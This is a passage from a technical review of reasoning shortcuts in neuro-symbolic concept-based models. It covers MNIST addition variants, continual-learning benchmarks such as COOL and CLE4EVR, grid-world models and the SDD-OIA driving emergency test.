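Full addition therefore serves as a control for the even-odd task, with the same images and the same rule but no missing pairs. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses it as a shortcut-free reference. This is correct for models that read the digits separately, even if each image has its own network. When Xu reran the unrestricted sum and product tasks with a separate network for each image, the only answer-preserving errors on products were 101 isolated ones, all with a true product of zero.

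The shifts also predict the model's answers on new pairs. Under the map with d = 3 and e = 2, the model reads 4 + 9 as 7 + 7 and answers 14 instead of 13. When one digit is even and the other is odd, the two shifts add up to ±1 or ±5, so the model gets every mixed sum wrong. But it gets 0 + 8, 2 + 6, 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 right, because one digit shifts up and the other shifts down by the same amount. None of these four sums occurred in training, yet a test on them alone would not reveal the shortcut.

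Correct readings of 4 and 9 would force d and e to be zero, so concept labels for those two digits should be enough to fix all ten. When Marconato and colleagues tried this, concept F1 stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, and reached 21.5 for Semantic Loss. The best Semantic Loss run read the 4s and 9s correctly but still misread the other digits, probably because the method predicts labels from concepts with a learned layer and so doesn't have to add the digits. When the team also rewarded the models for spreading their readings over all ten values, concept F1 rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks. Even with no shortcuts left in theory, correct concepts are guaranteed only if training reaches the best solution, which it often didn't in these tests.

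### Sums and products

The same 2023 paper has a smaller task that changes the rule instead of the pairs. It uses three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The team trained some models on the sums, some on the products and some on both, with 1,680 training examples.

Only one wrong mapping of the digits gives the right answer to all three sums. It maps 0 to 1, 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 4.

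| True digits | Digits read | Correct sum | Model's sum | Correct product | Model's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The map misreads all four digits and gets two of the three products wrong. It gets the third right only because swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change the result.

The measured scores follow the same pattern. Each cell gives label F1 and then concept F1.

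| Trained on | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Training on products allows different mistakes. Since 1 × 3 = 3, the model must either read 1 and 3 correctly or swap them. It must also read 0 correctly, because the other two products are zero. It can read 2 as any digit, because 2 appears only next to a zero. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read 2 correctly, and their concept scores are close to what three correct digits out of four would give. DeepProbLog's best run read only 0 correctly. If engineers reused a network trained on products for addition, misreading 2 would give the wrong answer for 0 + 2. Swapping 1 and 3 would also give the wrong answer for 0 + 1, but the right one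 for 1 + 3.

Training on both rules leaves no shortcut, because the only wrong map that fits the sums fails on the products. All three families of models then learned nearly perfect concepts. Since the images and pairs stayed the same and the extra labels did not directly identify individual digits, the improvement is strong evidence that the ambiguity of the single rules caused the misreadings. Joint training also raised the label scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which had failed to learn all the sums when trained on sums alone.

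But this experiment did not directly test reuse under a new rule. Marconato and colleagues write that concepts learned through a shortcut would fail at tasks such as multiplication, "as we show experimentally", but neither their main results nor their appendix reports how a model trained on sums scores on products. The failure is inferred from the concept scores and the arithmetic. The inference is certain for a model that follows the wrong map exactly. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had not fully learned the sums, so the map describes them only approximately, and their error rate on products is unknown.

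### Measured failures on unseen pairs

Later work did measure labels after an input shift. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) used MNIST-Half, a benchmark with only the digits 0 to 4. Its training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Song and Hoehndorf (2026) used the same design in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* and noted that it leaves 18 of the 25 ordered digit pairs to test unfamiliar combinations.

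The training sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. The other digits can shift, as long as 3 and 4 shift by the same amount as 2 in the opposite direction. For example, a model can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Any such model should read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly. If all ordered pairs are equally common, it reads 6 of 14 digits correctly in familiar pairs and 14 of 36 in unseen ones. It should get only 1 + 1 right among the 18 unseen sums.

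The first row of the table gives these predictions, and the others give the accuracies that van Krieken and colleagues report, in percent.

| Model | Familiar sums | Familiar digits | Unseen sums | Unseen digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a perfect shortcut | 100 | 42.9 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 39.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.6 | 42.9 | 0.5 | 38.9 |
| Diffusion model, variant A | 99.1 | 79.4 | 10.9 | 57.2 |
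| Diffusion model, variant B | 99.1 | 71.2 | 28.3 | 61.8 |

DeepProbLog's results match the prediction almost exactly. It adds whatever digits it reads, so the fall from 98 to 6 percent must come from its concepts, not its reasoning. Semantic Loss reads the digits as well as DeepProbLog does but does even worse on unseen sums. If it again used a learned layer to produce labels, as it did in 2023, that layer had no training examples for most of the new answers.

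The diffusion models are designed to represent the ambiguity. They start with both digits hidden and reveal them one at a time, so the second guess can depend on the first. For one pair of images, a model can give half its probability to (2, 3) and half to (3, 2). DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss can't express such a mixture because they treat the two digits as independent. Training rewards variant A of the diffusion model for staying uncertain over all readings, and variant B for staying uncertain only over those that give the correct sum.

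Both variants read more digits correctly and get more unseen sums right, as expected if bad grounding caused the failure. The recovery is only partial, and accuracy in reading digits from familiar pairs doesn't reliably predict it. Variant A reads more of these digits correctly than variant B but gets far fewer unseen sums right.

Part of the difference comes from how the model turns its guesses into an answer. By default, it draws 1,000 readings of the pair, adds up each one and returns the most common sum. Van Krieken and colleagues also tried choosing the most common value for each digit first and then adding. For variant A, this raised accuracy on unseen sums from 11 to 44 percent without retraining, but lowered it on familiar sums from 99 to 79 percent. Accuracy fell on familiar sums because the model's guesses about the two digits depend on each other, and choosing each digit separately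 can combine halves of different readings. It rose on unseen sums because the learned dependence is misleading for those pairs.

Two comparisons help to separate grounding from other explanations. On addition of four-digit numbers, which has no shortcuts, the diffusion model got 92.5 percent of sums right, while the best earlier approximate method got 92.6 percent. Its advantage on MNIST-Half is therefore unlikely to come from a generally stronger network. The second comparison adds BEARS, an ensemble of predictors trained to disagree about the concepts, to DeepProbLog. On unseen pairs, BEARS cut the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 87 to 38 points, which can help a person decide when to step in. But the model read hardly any more digits correctly, and its accuracy on unseen sums rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

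The even-odd task was harder. Variant B raised digit accuracy on familiar pairs from less than 1 percent to 20 percent, and its digit accuracy on unseen pairs was 14 percent. But it got only 0.02 percent of the unseen sums right, compared with 7 percent for DeepProbLog. Choosing each digit separately raised variant B's accuracy on these sums to about 5 percent. A sum is correct only if both digits are correct or their errors cancel, so a modest improvement in digit accuracy may not improve accuracy on sums at all.

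### Showing the model what each digit looks like

A few labelled images can help much more. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave their models one labelled example of each digit to use as a prototype. Their network turns every image into a list of numbers and compares it with the prototypes' lists. The closer an image is to the prototype for 4, the more probability the model gives to 4. Training still uses the sums, but it now also uses these similarities. On the even-odd task, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4 to 96 percent.

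In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) combined prototypes with a search through digit pairs that have the correct sum. They trained on pairs of the same parity and tested on pairs that mix even and odd digits, where the shifts by d and e no longer cancel. An earlier method that guides a similar search only by the network's own predictions read 27 percent of the digits correctly. With one labelled image per digit, the new method read 96 percent correctly. If its errors on the two images are independent, it should read both digits correctly in about 92 percent of pairs. This is the clearest sign in the digit experiments that correct grounding still works when the test pairs differ from the training pairs, although the 96 percent figure measures digits, not sums.

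Another way to make models learn the right digits is to add training pairs. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) did this with MNIST-Half, adding one sum at a time. With the original four sums, the two best methods both correctly read 41.1 percent of the test images of the digits 0 to 4, roughly the share of 0s and 1s among those images. Models trained with these methods had evidently learned the same kind of shortcut as the models above.

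Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the training set leaves only the correct reading of 2, and therefore of 3 and 4, so no shortcuts remain. NeurASP, which combines a network with a logic solver, rose to 97.4 percent. Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as matrices, reached only 68.3 percent. It reached 99.5 percent after they also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, although these sums rule out no further readings. As with the labels for 4 and 9, training did not reliably find the right concepts even when the training set determined them.

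DeepProbLog scored 0.2 percent at every stage of this experiment, but a reasoning shortcut can't explain that. Any digit map that fits the original four sums assigns 0 and 1 correctly and would score about 41 percent. DeepProbLog learned such a map in the experiments of van Krieken and colleagues. The low score more likely comes from the short training (five passes over 10,000 examples) or the task setup, so it is weak evidence that DeepProbLog can't use extra sums.

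Takemura and Inoue also varied the rule. The label was the remainder when the sum is divided by k, for values of k from 2 to 10. The smaller k is, the fewer digits the labels distinguish. If k is 5, a model can read every 7 as a 2 without changing any label. For k between 2 and 5, every method had difficulty reading the digits, even with 25,600 training examples. At moderate values of k, DeepProbLog was among the better methods.

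### Why these failure rates do not carry over

Digit tasks are good for establishing causes because researchers can keep the images, change only the training pairs or only the rule, and know in advance which misreadings each change should remove. DeepProbLog's results on MNIST-Half match the arithmetic, which would be very hard to explain if something other than the digit map were responsible.

The experiments can't show how common such failures are in other applications, because researchers chose the training pairs so that wrong readings of the digits would fit. Someone who just wanted a digit reader would have no reason to leave out 84 of the 100 pairs. If a model reads each digit separately and trains on all 100, no misreading fits every pair. The near-total failure on the even-odd task therefore results from training on only the other 16.

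Results on other tasks could be better or worse than on digit arithmetic. Each digit image shows one object with one clear value, and the two values fully determine the label. A street scene contains many objects, some of them partly hidden. Training sets of street scenes also lack some combinations, but which ones are missing depends on what the cameras happened to record, and with 21 concepts nobody can work out by hand which misreadings these gaps allow.

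## Tests on sequences of tasks

A model in use often has to keep learning as new kinds of input arrive. In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another and keeps little or no data from earlier ones. Neural networks tend to do badly at this because training on a new task overwrites what they learned on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Neuro-symbolic predictors ought to have an advantage, because the network doesn't have to learn the rules and so can't forget them, and because a concept such as "this digit is a 4" means the same thing in every task.

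In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues built three sequences of tasks to test the limits of this advantage. One, a long sequence of digit sums, is a control because its labels determine the concepts. The other two, a two-stage digit task and a comparison of coloured shapes, allow reasoning shortcuts. The rules stay the same throughout each sequence and only the inputs change.

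Fine-tuning, the simplest method in the comparison, just continues training on the new task. Replay methods keep a small set of old examples and mix them into later training. Experience Replay (ER) stores each example with its correct label, Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores it with the label scores the earlier model gave, and DER++ stores both.

### A control without shortcuts

The control has nine stages. Stage t, counting from 0, contains every pair of digits that adds up to 2t or 2t + 1. The first stages contain only small digits. Once the sums pass 9, the small digits start to disappear, and a model without replay forgets them.

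If the same network reads both images, the sums in each stage determine the value of every digit in it. In the stage with sums 6 and 7, for example, the pair 3 + 3 = 6 leaves only one possible reading of 3. Then 3 + 4 = 7 determines 4, 2 + 4 = 6 determines 2, 2 + 5 = 7 determines 5, and the same reasoning gives 1, 6, 0 and 7.

The team trained DeepProbLog on this sequence without concept labels and then tested it on all nine stages. With fine-tuning alone, it got 7 percent of both the sums and the digits right. ER raised these figures to 44 and 62 percent, and DER raised them to 68 and 81 percent. Replaying old labels therefore preserves the concepts reasonably well when the labels determine them.

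The fixed rules also helped. A concept bottleneck model has to learn how to add instead. Trained with DER and given concept labels for 10 percent of the examples, it still read 53 percent of the digits correctly after the last stage, but got only 19 percent of the sums right. It could learn the task, since both types of model reached about 96 percent on sums when they trained on all the stages at once.

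### Adding digits in two stages

The two-stage task begins with the same four sums of even digits as the single-task experiment: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. A model can again read 0, 2 and 4 too high by d, and 6 and 8 too low by d, for any d from 0 to 5, without changing any of the sums. Here, however, the model must read the odd digits correctly, because the second stage contains every pair of them, including 1 + 1 and 3 + 3. This assumes that a single deterministic extractor reads both images, so a given digit always gets the same reading.

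The team tested the models on 4,000 pairs in combinations that neither stage contained. There are 36 such combinations, ignoring order. For any d other than 0, the shift predicts the model's answer to each of them:

- 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 stay right, as in the single-task experiment.
- The other nine pairs of even digits are off by 2d. If d is 5, the model reads 2 + 4 as 7 + 9 and answers 16.
- All 25 pairs of an even and an odd digit are off by d. If d is 5, the model reads 1 + 4 as 1 + 9 and answers 10.

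A model with a complete shortcut should therefore get 2 of the 36 combinations right, or about 6 percent if they are equally common in the test. The replay models often learned the shift with d = 5. The team attributes this to the resemblance between a handwritten 4 and a 9. Once the model reads 4 as 9, the training sums force it to read 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3.

Without concept labels, accuracy on unseen combinations averaged 3 to 13 percent, depending on the method. These runs are hard to interpret because accuracy with the replay methods was only 36 to 45 percent even on familiar sums, and it varied a lot from run to run. Poor training probably caused some of the failures.

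The results are clearer for models that received concept labels for 1 percent of the training set, or about 30 examples per stage. The table gives these results in percent. COOL is the team's own method, and "Fresh start" is a new model trained only on the odd digits.

| Method | Familiar sums | Digits | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a complete shortcut | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| Fresh start | 58.1 | 49.3 | 12.9 |
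| Fine-tuning | 57.5 | 49.2 | 12.9 |
| ER | 70.0 | 48.9 | 7.6 |
| DER | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
| DER++ | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 |
| COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |

The replay methods read about half the digits correctly, as one would expect if they read nearly all the odd digits correctly and nearly all the even ones wrongly. They did better than fine-tuning on familiar sums but worse on unseen ones, where they did worse even than a model that had never trained on an even digit. Presumably that model's misreadings of even digits happen to cancel in some unseen pairs, whereas replay pushes the errors towards a pattern that cancels almost only in the replayed pairs.

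The shortcut was still incomplete. The score for familiar sums is the average of the two stages, so if DER got nearly all the odd sums right, it got only a little over half of the even sums right.

*LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for generating tests of learning over time, describes this task as a change in sampling that dramatically raises the chance of a shortcut. The change has two parts, the order of the stages and the missing pairs, and only the missing pairs make the shortcut possible. Marconato's team found that a model trained on both stages together without concept labels was still very likely to learn a shortcut. The order matters because a model can learn the even digits correctly in the first stage and then lose them in the second.

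### How the second stage corrupts a good concept

Suppose the model has learned from concept labels to read 4 and 6 correctly by the end of the even stage. In the odd stage, all the new images show odd digits, so training on them reinforces only odd readings, and the model starts to read a 4 as a 9.

The replay store now supplies an old example, a 4 and a 6 with the label 10. The model reads the 4 as 9, so it predicts 9 + 6 = 15 and its training loss rises. Training can lower the loss by restoring the reading of 4 or by changing the reading of 6 to 1, since 9 + 1 is also 10. The second change is probably easier at this point, because the new data keep training the network to produce 1s and 9s. Whenever d is odd, all five even digits get odd readings, so the model can get every old sum right without using an even value.

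Once the model classifies the pair (4, 6) as (9, 1), replay no longer corrects it, because both pairs give a sum of 10 with certainty and so reach the same maximum likelihood. For the same reason, storing the old model's label scores, as DER does, doesn't help.

Providing concept labels for 10 percent of the training set didn't solve this. DER's digit accuracy stayed at 49.5 percent and its accuracy on unseen sums at 6.8 percent. With these labels, the model learned the right concepts in each stage, but nothing in its training preserved the concepts for even digits afterwards.

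### Replaying concepts as well as labels

COOL, short for "concept-level continual learning", stores what the old model read as well as the label. For each replayed example it adds this penalty to the training loss:

α × KL(new concept probabilities ‖ stored concept probabilities) − β × log p(correct label),

where α and β are chosen weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It becomes large when the new model favours a reading to which the old model gave little probability. If the old model gave probability 0.001 to reading a certain 4 as a 9, and the new model is certain that it is a 9, the divergence for that digit is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. The label part of the penalty is zero if the model also reads the accompanying 6 as a 1.

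The team justified this with a bound on the average loss over all t tasks so far, which is at most

(1/t) × loss on the new task + ((t − 1)/t) × (old model's loss on earlier tasks + γ × total change in concept probabilities),

where γ is a constant that depends on the network, rules and data. If the old model did well and its concepts have barely moved, the new model must also do well on the old tasks. But the losses in this bound are label losses, so a model that has kept the same shortcut throughout satisfies it just as well as a correct one. The bound also says nothing about combinations outside the old tasks. COOL therefore needs something else to make the concepts right in the first place, and in tasks with shortcuts this is the small set of annotated examples.

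On the two-stage digit task, COOL read 78 percent of digits correctly and got 53 percent of unseen sums right with 1 percent annotation. The team reports that COOL beat DER by about 40 points on unseen sums, but the full results show a gap of 46 points with 1 percent annotation and 50 with 10 percent. If COOL read nearly all the odd digits correctly, its 78 percent overall accuracy means it misread about four in ten of the even ones.

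COOL got 68 percent of familiar sums right, compared with 76 percent for DER. Someone choosing between them by their scores on the original tasks would pick DER, which fails on almost every new combination.

On the control, COOL needed no concept labels. Its final scores of 72 percent on sums and 85 percent on digits were slightly above DER's, but within the variation between runs. It had a clearer advantage on stages it had not yet trained on. When tested on the next stage just before training on it, COOL scored an average of 83 points above an untrained network, while DER scored 45 points above it.

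### Comparing coloured shapes

In CLE4EVR, each image is a computer rendering of two objects on a grey background. The model must decide whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Ten colours and ten shapes are divided among five tasks, so each task has two colours and two shapes of its own. For example, red and grey occur only in the first task, and orange and pink only in the last. A separate detector finds the objects, and the extractor then reads the colour and shape of each one individually.

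The labels give very little information about which colour is which. In each task, the model only has to give the two colours different names. With ten names available, it can do this in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, so across the five tasks there are 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, ways to name the colours, and only one is correct. The same count applies to shapes.

The next table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns of figures are for models without concept labels, and the last three are for models with concept labels for 1 percent of the training set (about 12 images per task).

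| Method | Labels (none) | Concepts (none) | Unseen (none) | Labels (1%) | Concepts (1%) | Unseen (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.9 | 9.2 | 25.0 | 43.5 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| ER | 85.3 | 10.2 | 26.3 | 72.8 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| DER | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| DER++ | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

Without concept labels, replay (ER) preserved the labels much better than fine-tuning, with 85 percent label accuracy compared with 45 percent. But it identified colours and shapes about as well as random guessing, and its accuracy on unseen combinations barely changed.

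Reusing names across tasks accounts for the figure of about 25 percent. The unseen images combine objects from different tasks, such as a red cube and a pink diamond, so the right answer is always "neither". If the model uses the same two colour names in every task, two colours from different tasks get the same name half the time. If it does the same with shapes, both the colours and the shapes get different names in only a quarter of the images. If the model instead chose its two names at random from all ten in each task, two colours from different tasks would get different names 90 percent of the time, and it would score about 81 percent. Training evidently favours shortcuts that reuse a few names.

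DER's results with 1 percent annotation suggest that it reads every colour as orange or pink and every shape as one of the last task's two shapes. Its concept accuracy was 19 percent, close to the one-fifth expected in that case. More annotation did not help the label-based methods much. Their best result on unseen combinations was 45 percent, from a method that limits changes to the network's outputs, and it varied widely between runs.

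COOL reached 91 percent on unseen combinations with 1 percent annotation, 66 points more than DER, although the team again gives the difference as about 60 in its summary. Without annotation it scored 26 percent, no better than DER. Annotation and concept replay therefore worked only in combination, on scenes as on digits. This is the strongest evidence in the study for the proposed mechanism, because the network, rules and training images were the same in all of these comparisons.

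The unseen scenes are a narrower test than the unseen sums. A model that always answered "neither" would score 100 percent. A model that gave every colour and shape its own wrong name would too, because the rule depends only on whether two names match. The test can therefore detect merged concepts but not swapped ones.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a later version of this task, in which the model looks for two objects that match in both colour and shape. Even if all colours and shapes occur, the model can rename colours consistently, for example by swapping "red" and "blue" everywhere, without changing any label. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten distinct names to ten colours. The suite's description overlooks these renamings and says the only remaining shortcuts assign one object's properties to the other. The 2023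 study does note that comparisons can identify shapes only up to a permutation.

### Stored concepts can preserve a mistake

COOL's failure without annotation has a parallel in ordinary image classifiers. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) studies classifiers that keep their accuracy over a sequence of tasks while their attention moves from the object to the background. Earlier methods tried to prevent this by storing a map of the image regions the classifier relied on and penalising later changes. If the classifier already relied on the background when the map was stored, the penalty reinforced the mistake. Elisha and colleagues replaced the stored maps with targets that don't depend on the classifier. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a separate image model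 marks where they appear. This improved accuracy and reduced forgetting on five benchmarks.

In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) applied an approach closer to COOL's to a concept bottleneck model. When new classes arrive, their method records the old network's concept outputs on the new images and trains the updated network to stay close to them. It needs no old images. It also needs no hand-made concept labels, because a model trained on matched images and text supplies the initial concept values. They report an average accuracy gain of 36 percent over earlier interpretable methods. That figure measures accuracy in predicting class labels, so it doesn't show whether the preserved concepts were right.

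A corrupted concept may still be recoverable. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on sequences of two or ten tasks and tracked thousands of small visual features inside the networks. Many features from an old task seemed to disappear after training on a new one. When the team fitted a linear map from the new network's internal activity back to the old network's, many of the features reappeared, although fewer did as the number of later tasks grew. The study did not cover neuro-symbolic predictors, but by analogy, a network that has come to label every 4 as a 9 might still distinguish the two internally. Recovering the distinction this way would require some old images and the old network's activity on them, and it would help only if the old network had the right concept.

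### Changing the rules over time

In the 2023 study's sequences, the inputs shift from task to task, but the rules (addition, and a comparison of colour and shape) stay the same. According to the team, COOL can also handle new rules and new concepts, but these experiments don't test that. Two studies from 2026 reuse concepts under new rules, in simulated environments where an agent has to reach a goal.

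*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) presents a model that predicts how an environment changes as an agent acts. The model computes the agent's reward by applying a rule, supplied by the designer, to a few named properties, such as the agent's position. To give the agent a new task, the designer replaces the rule.

This works only if the position readings are right, and the original reward may not ensure that. Suppose a grid has 25 cells and the agent gets a reward in one of them. A model that learns positions from this reward alone has to distinguish the goal cell from the rest, but it can mistake the other 24 cells for one another. If the designer moves the goal, the model may predict the reward in the wrong place. Tamassia and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach and use position labels to address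 it. If only some positions are labelled, the model may mistake unlabelled cells for labelled ones. It will then predict rewards where there are none if one of those labelled cells becomes the new goal. They suggest discouraging overconfident readings to reduce this risk.

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. Their model learns to locate agents, walls, lava and doors in images of small grid worlds without labels for these concepts. It learns only from rules about how the world changes from one step to the next and labels for whole episodes, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The team then froze the concept extractor and changed the environment. One version had three times as much lava. In another, the door opened and closed at every step, and the team replaced the rules to match.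 The model identified concepts much more accurately than a purely neural model and an earlier neuro-symbolic one, and its plans were more reliable in both familiar and changed environments.

The rules in these grid worlds are complete and correct, and every object is visible, so the model gets far more information about its concepts than it would from one label per image. Even so, Andreoni and colleagues had to block one wrong solution by hand. Under one of their rules, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. A model can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. During training, the team therefore kept such rules from changing the concepts in the "if" part, so that the model had to learn about walls instead.

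## Simulated driving under an emergency rule

The agents in the grid-world studies learned in small environments from whole sequences of moves, but in driving tasks each image comes with labels for the correct actions and little else. The most direct test of a rule change in driving is SDD-OIA, a collection of computer-rendered traffic scenes. Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues built it for *rsbench*, the 2024 benchmark suite that also includes the later version of the coloured-shapes task. They trained five models under ordinary traffic rules, then tested them on scenes in which an emergency allows the vehicle to cross a red light. All five did worse. Wrongly grounded concepts would cause such a drop, but so would several other things, and these causes can't be told apart from the published scores.

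### Scenes, concepts and ordinary rules

SDD-OIA imitates BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images, and uses the same concepts, actions and rules by default. Each image shows a 3D street scene made with the graphics program Blender. The dataset has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 for validation, 1,464 for ordinary testing and 1,000 for the emergency test.

The model uses 21 yes/no concepts to give a yes or no answer for each of four actions: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Nine concepts concern the road ahead, such as a red light, a green light, a traffic sign or a car, while six concern turning left and six concern turning right. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives this grouping and the rules for turning. The car can turn left if there is a left lane, a green signal for it or traffic to follow into it. An obstacle on the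 left, a solid line or the lack of a left lane prevents the turn.

For the road ahead, the rules are:

- A green light, traffic to follow or a clear road means "forward".
- A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means "stop".
- "Stop" excludes "forward".

Pedestrians count as obstacles. According to the project site, mistaking them for red lights is a common shortcut in BDD-OIA, and models learn similar shortcuts in SDD-OIA.

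The image generator first picks a combination of actions, then picks concepts that lead to those actions, and finally renders a scene that shows the concepts. Researchers can therefore decide which actions and concepts appear in each part of the dataset. They also know the true concepts in every image without paying anyone to label them.

### The emergency exception

The emergency test adds a variable called "emergency", which determines which rules apply. The project site prints the formula for stopping as

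(not emergency ⇒ original rule) and (not emergency ⇒ alternative rule).

This must be a misprint, because both rules would then apply on an ordinary drive and neither would apply in an emergency. To match the site's own description, the formula has to be

(not emergency ⇒ original rule) and (emergency ⇒ alternative rule).

The turning rules change in the same way. The only exception the site describes is for red lights, so the vehicle should still stop for pedestrians.

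The 21 concepts do not include "emergency". A neuro-symbolic predictor doesn't need to detect an emergency in the image, because an engineer can switch the rules without changing the concept extractor. As in the ambulance example, the danger arises when the extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights.

### Five models before and after

Two of the models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, use the supplied rules, while the concept bottleneck model learns its own. The plain neural network predicts the actions directly from the image. The fifth model builds on CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images.

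The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1.

| Model | Label F1, ordinary rules | Label F1, emergency | Fall | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CLIP-based | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Some of the concept errors made by DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are probably ordinary mistakes that better training would correct, although the two models' scores look much like those of a reasoning shortcut. The plain network scored 0.93, so the images contain enough information for a much better label score than theirs. The concept bottleneck model, at 0.60, hadn't learned the ordinary task well enough for its errors to count as a shortcut.

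The concept bottleneck model had the best concept score and lost 0.15, while the CLIP-based model had the worst and lost only 0.09. If poor concepts caused the falls, the models with better concepts should have lost less. When the plain network is excluded, the order is almost the reverse.

Unlike the other models, the plain network doesn't output concepts, so any concept score for it has to come from a separate tool that reads concepts from its internal activity after training. This score measures how much information about the concepts the tool can find there, but the network's decisions may not depend on that information.

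The lack of correlation is weak evidence against the grounding explanation, because four of the five concept scores lie between 0.43 and 0.49, a range too narrow to rank the models reliably. For a concept that appears in half the images, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5, so some of these models may be doing little better than guessing.

An average over 21 concepts is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts the few that matter in an emergency. A model that predicted the nine concepts for the road ahead perfectly but scored zero on the twelve for turning would have a concept F1 of 9/21, or 0.43, yet it would never make a mistake about stopping. A model that predicted everything perfectly except pedestrians and red lights, on which it scored zero, would have a concept F1 of 19/21, or 0.90, and it might drive at pedestrians. Separate scores for the three groups in the BEARS paper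 would help, and scores for red lights and for each kind of obstacle would help more.

### What the plain network's fall measures

Engineers cannot give the plain network a new rule, because it has no separate rule to replace. Unless the emergency is visible in the image or supplied as an extra input, the network will keep giving the answers it learned for ordinary driving. On familiar images, its score under the emergency rule would then just measure how often the ordinary answer is still correct. Even a network that recognised every red light and pedestrian would lose points whenever that answer was wrong.

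A driving score can change when only the standard changes. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, compared results under three formal versions of its traffic rules and found that the choice of version significantly affected them. The comparison did not involve reusing concepts.

The concept bottleneck model has the same limitation as the plain network, because it learned its own step from concepts to actions. The two started far apart, at 0.60 and 0.93, but ended almost level, at 0.45 and 0.47. A change in the correct answers would produce roughly this pattern, because a model that learned the old answers better loses more when they change.

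This explanation doesn't fit the CLIP-based model if that model also goes from images to actions without separate rules. It and the plain network both matched the ordinary labels closely, so they must have agreed with each other on most ordinary images. If only the correct answers had changed, their performance should have dropped by similar amounts, but the plain network's dropped five times as much.

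The most likely explanation is that the images also changed, and CLIP's broad pretraining made the model based on it less sensitive to the change. Most of the plain network's drop would then come from an input shift. The ordinary answers would also still be mostly right in the emergency test, because the CLIP-based model had learned only those answers and scored 0.81.

### Whether the images changed too

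*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) gives more direct evidence of an input shift. It uses SDD-OIA in a later experiment and describes the dataset's 1,000 extra images as holding out different action configurations, which are combinations of the four yes/no actions. There are 16 combinations, or 12 if "stop" and "forward" cannot both be "yes". Because the generator starts from the actions, a different set of configurations leads to different concepts and therefore to different scenes.

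The emergency rule could unintentionally change how often each scene appears, even if the generator picked each action as often as before. In the simplified task, a scene shows a clear road, a lone red light, a lone pedestrian, or both hazards together. Suppose the generator picks "go" and "stop" equally often, then chooses evenly among the scenes that lead to that answer. Under the ordinary rule, half the images show a clear road, and each of the other three scenes makes up a sixth. Under the emergency rule, a lone red light means "go", so all four scenes are equally common. The share of images with a pedestrian therefore rises from a third to a half.

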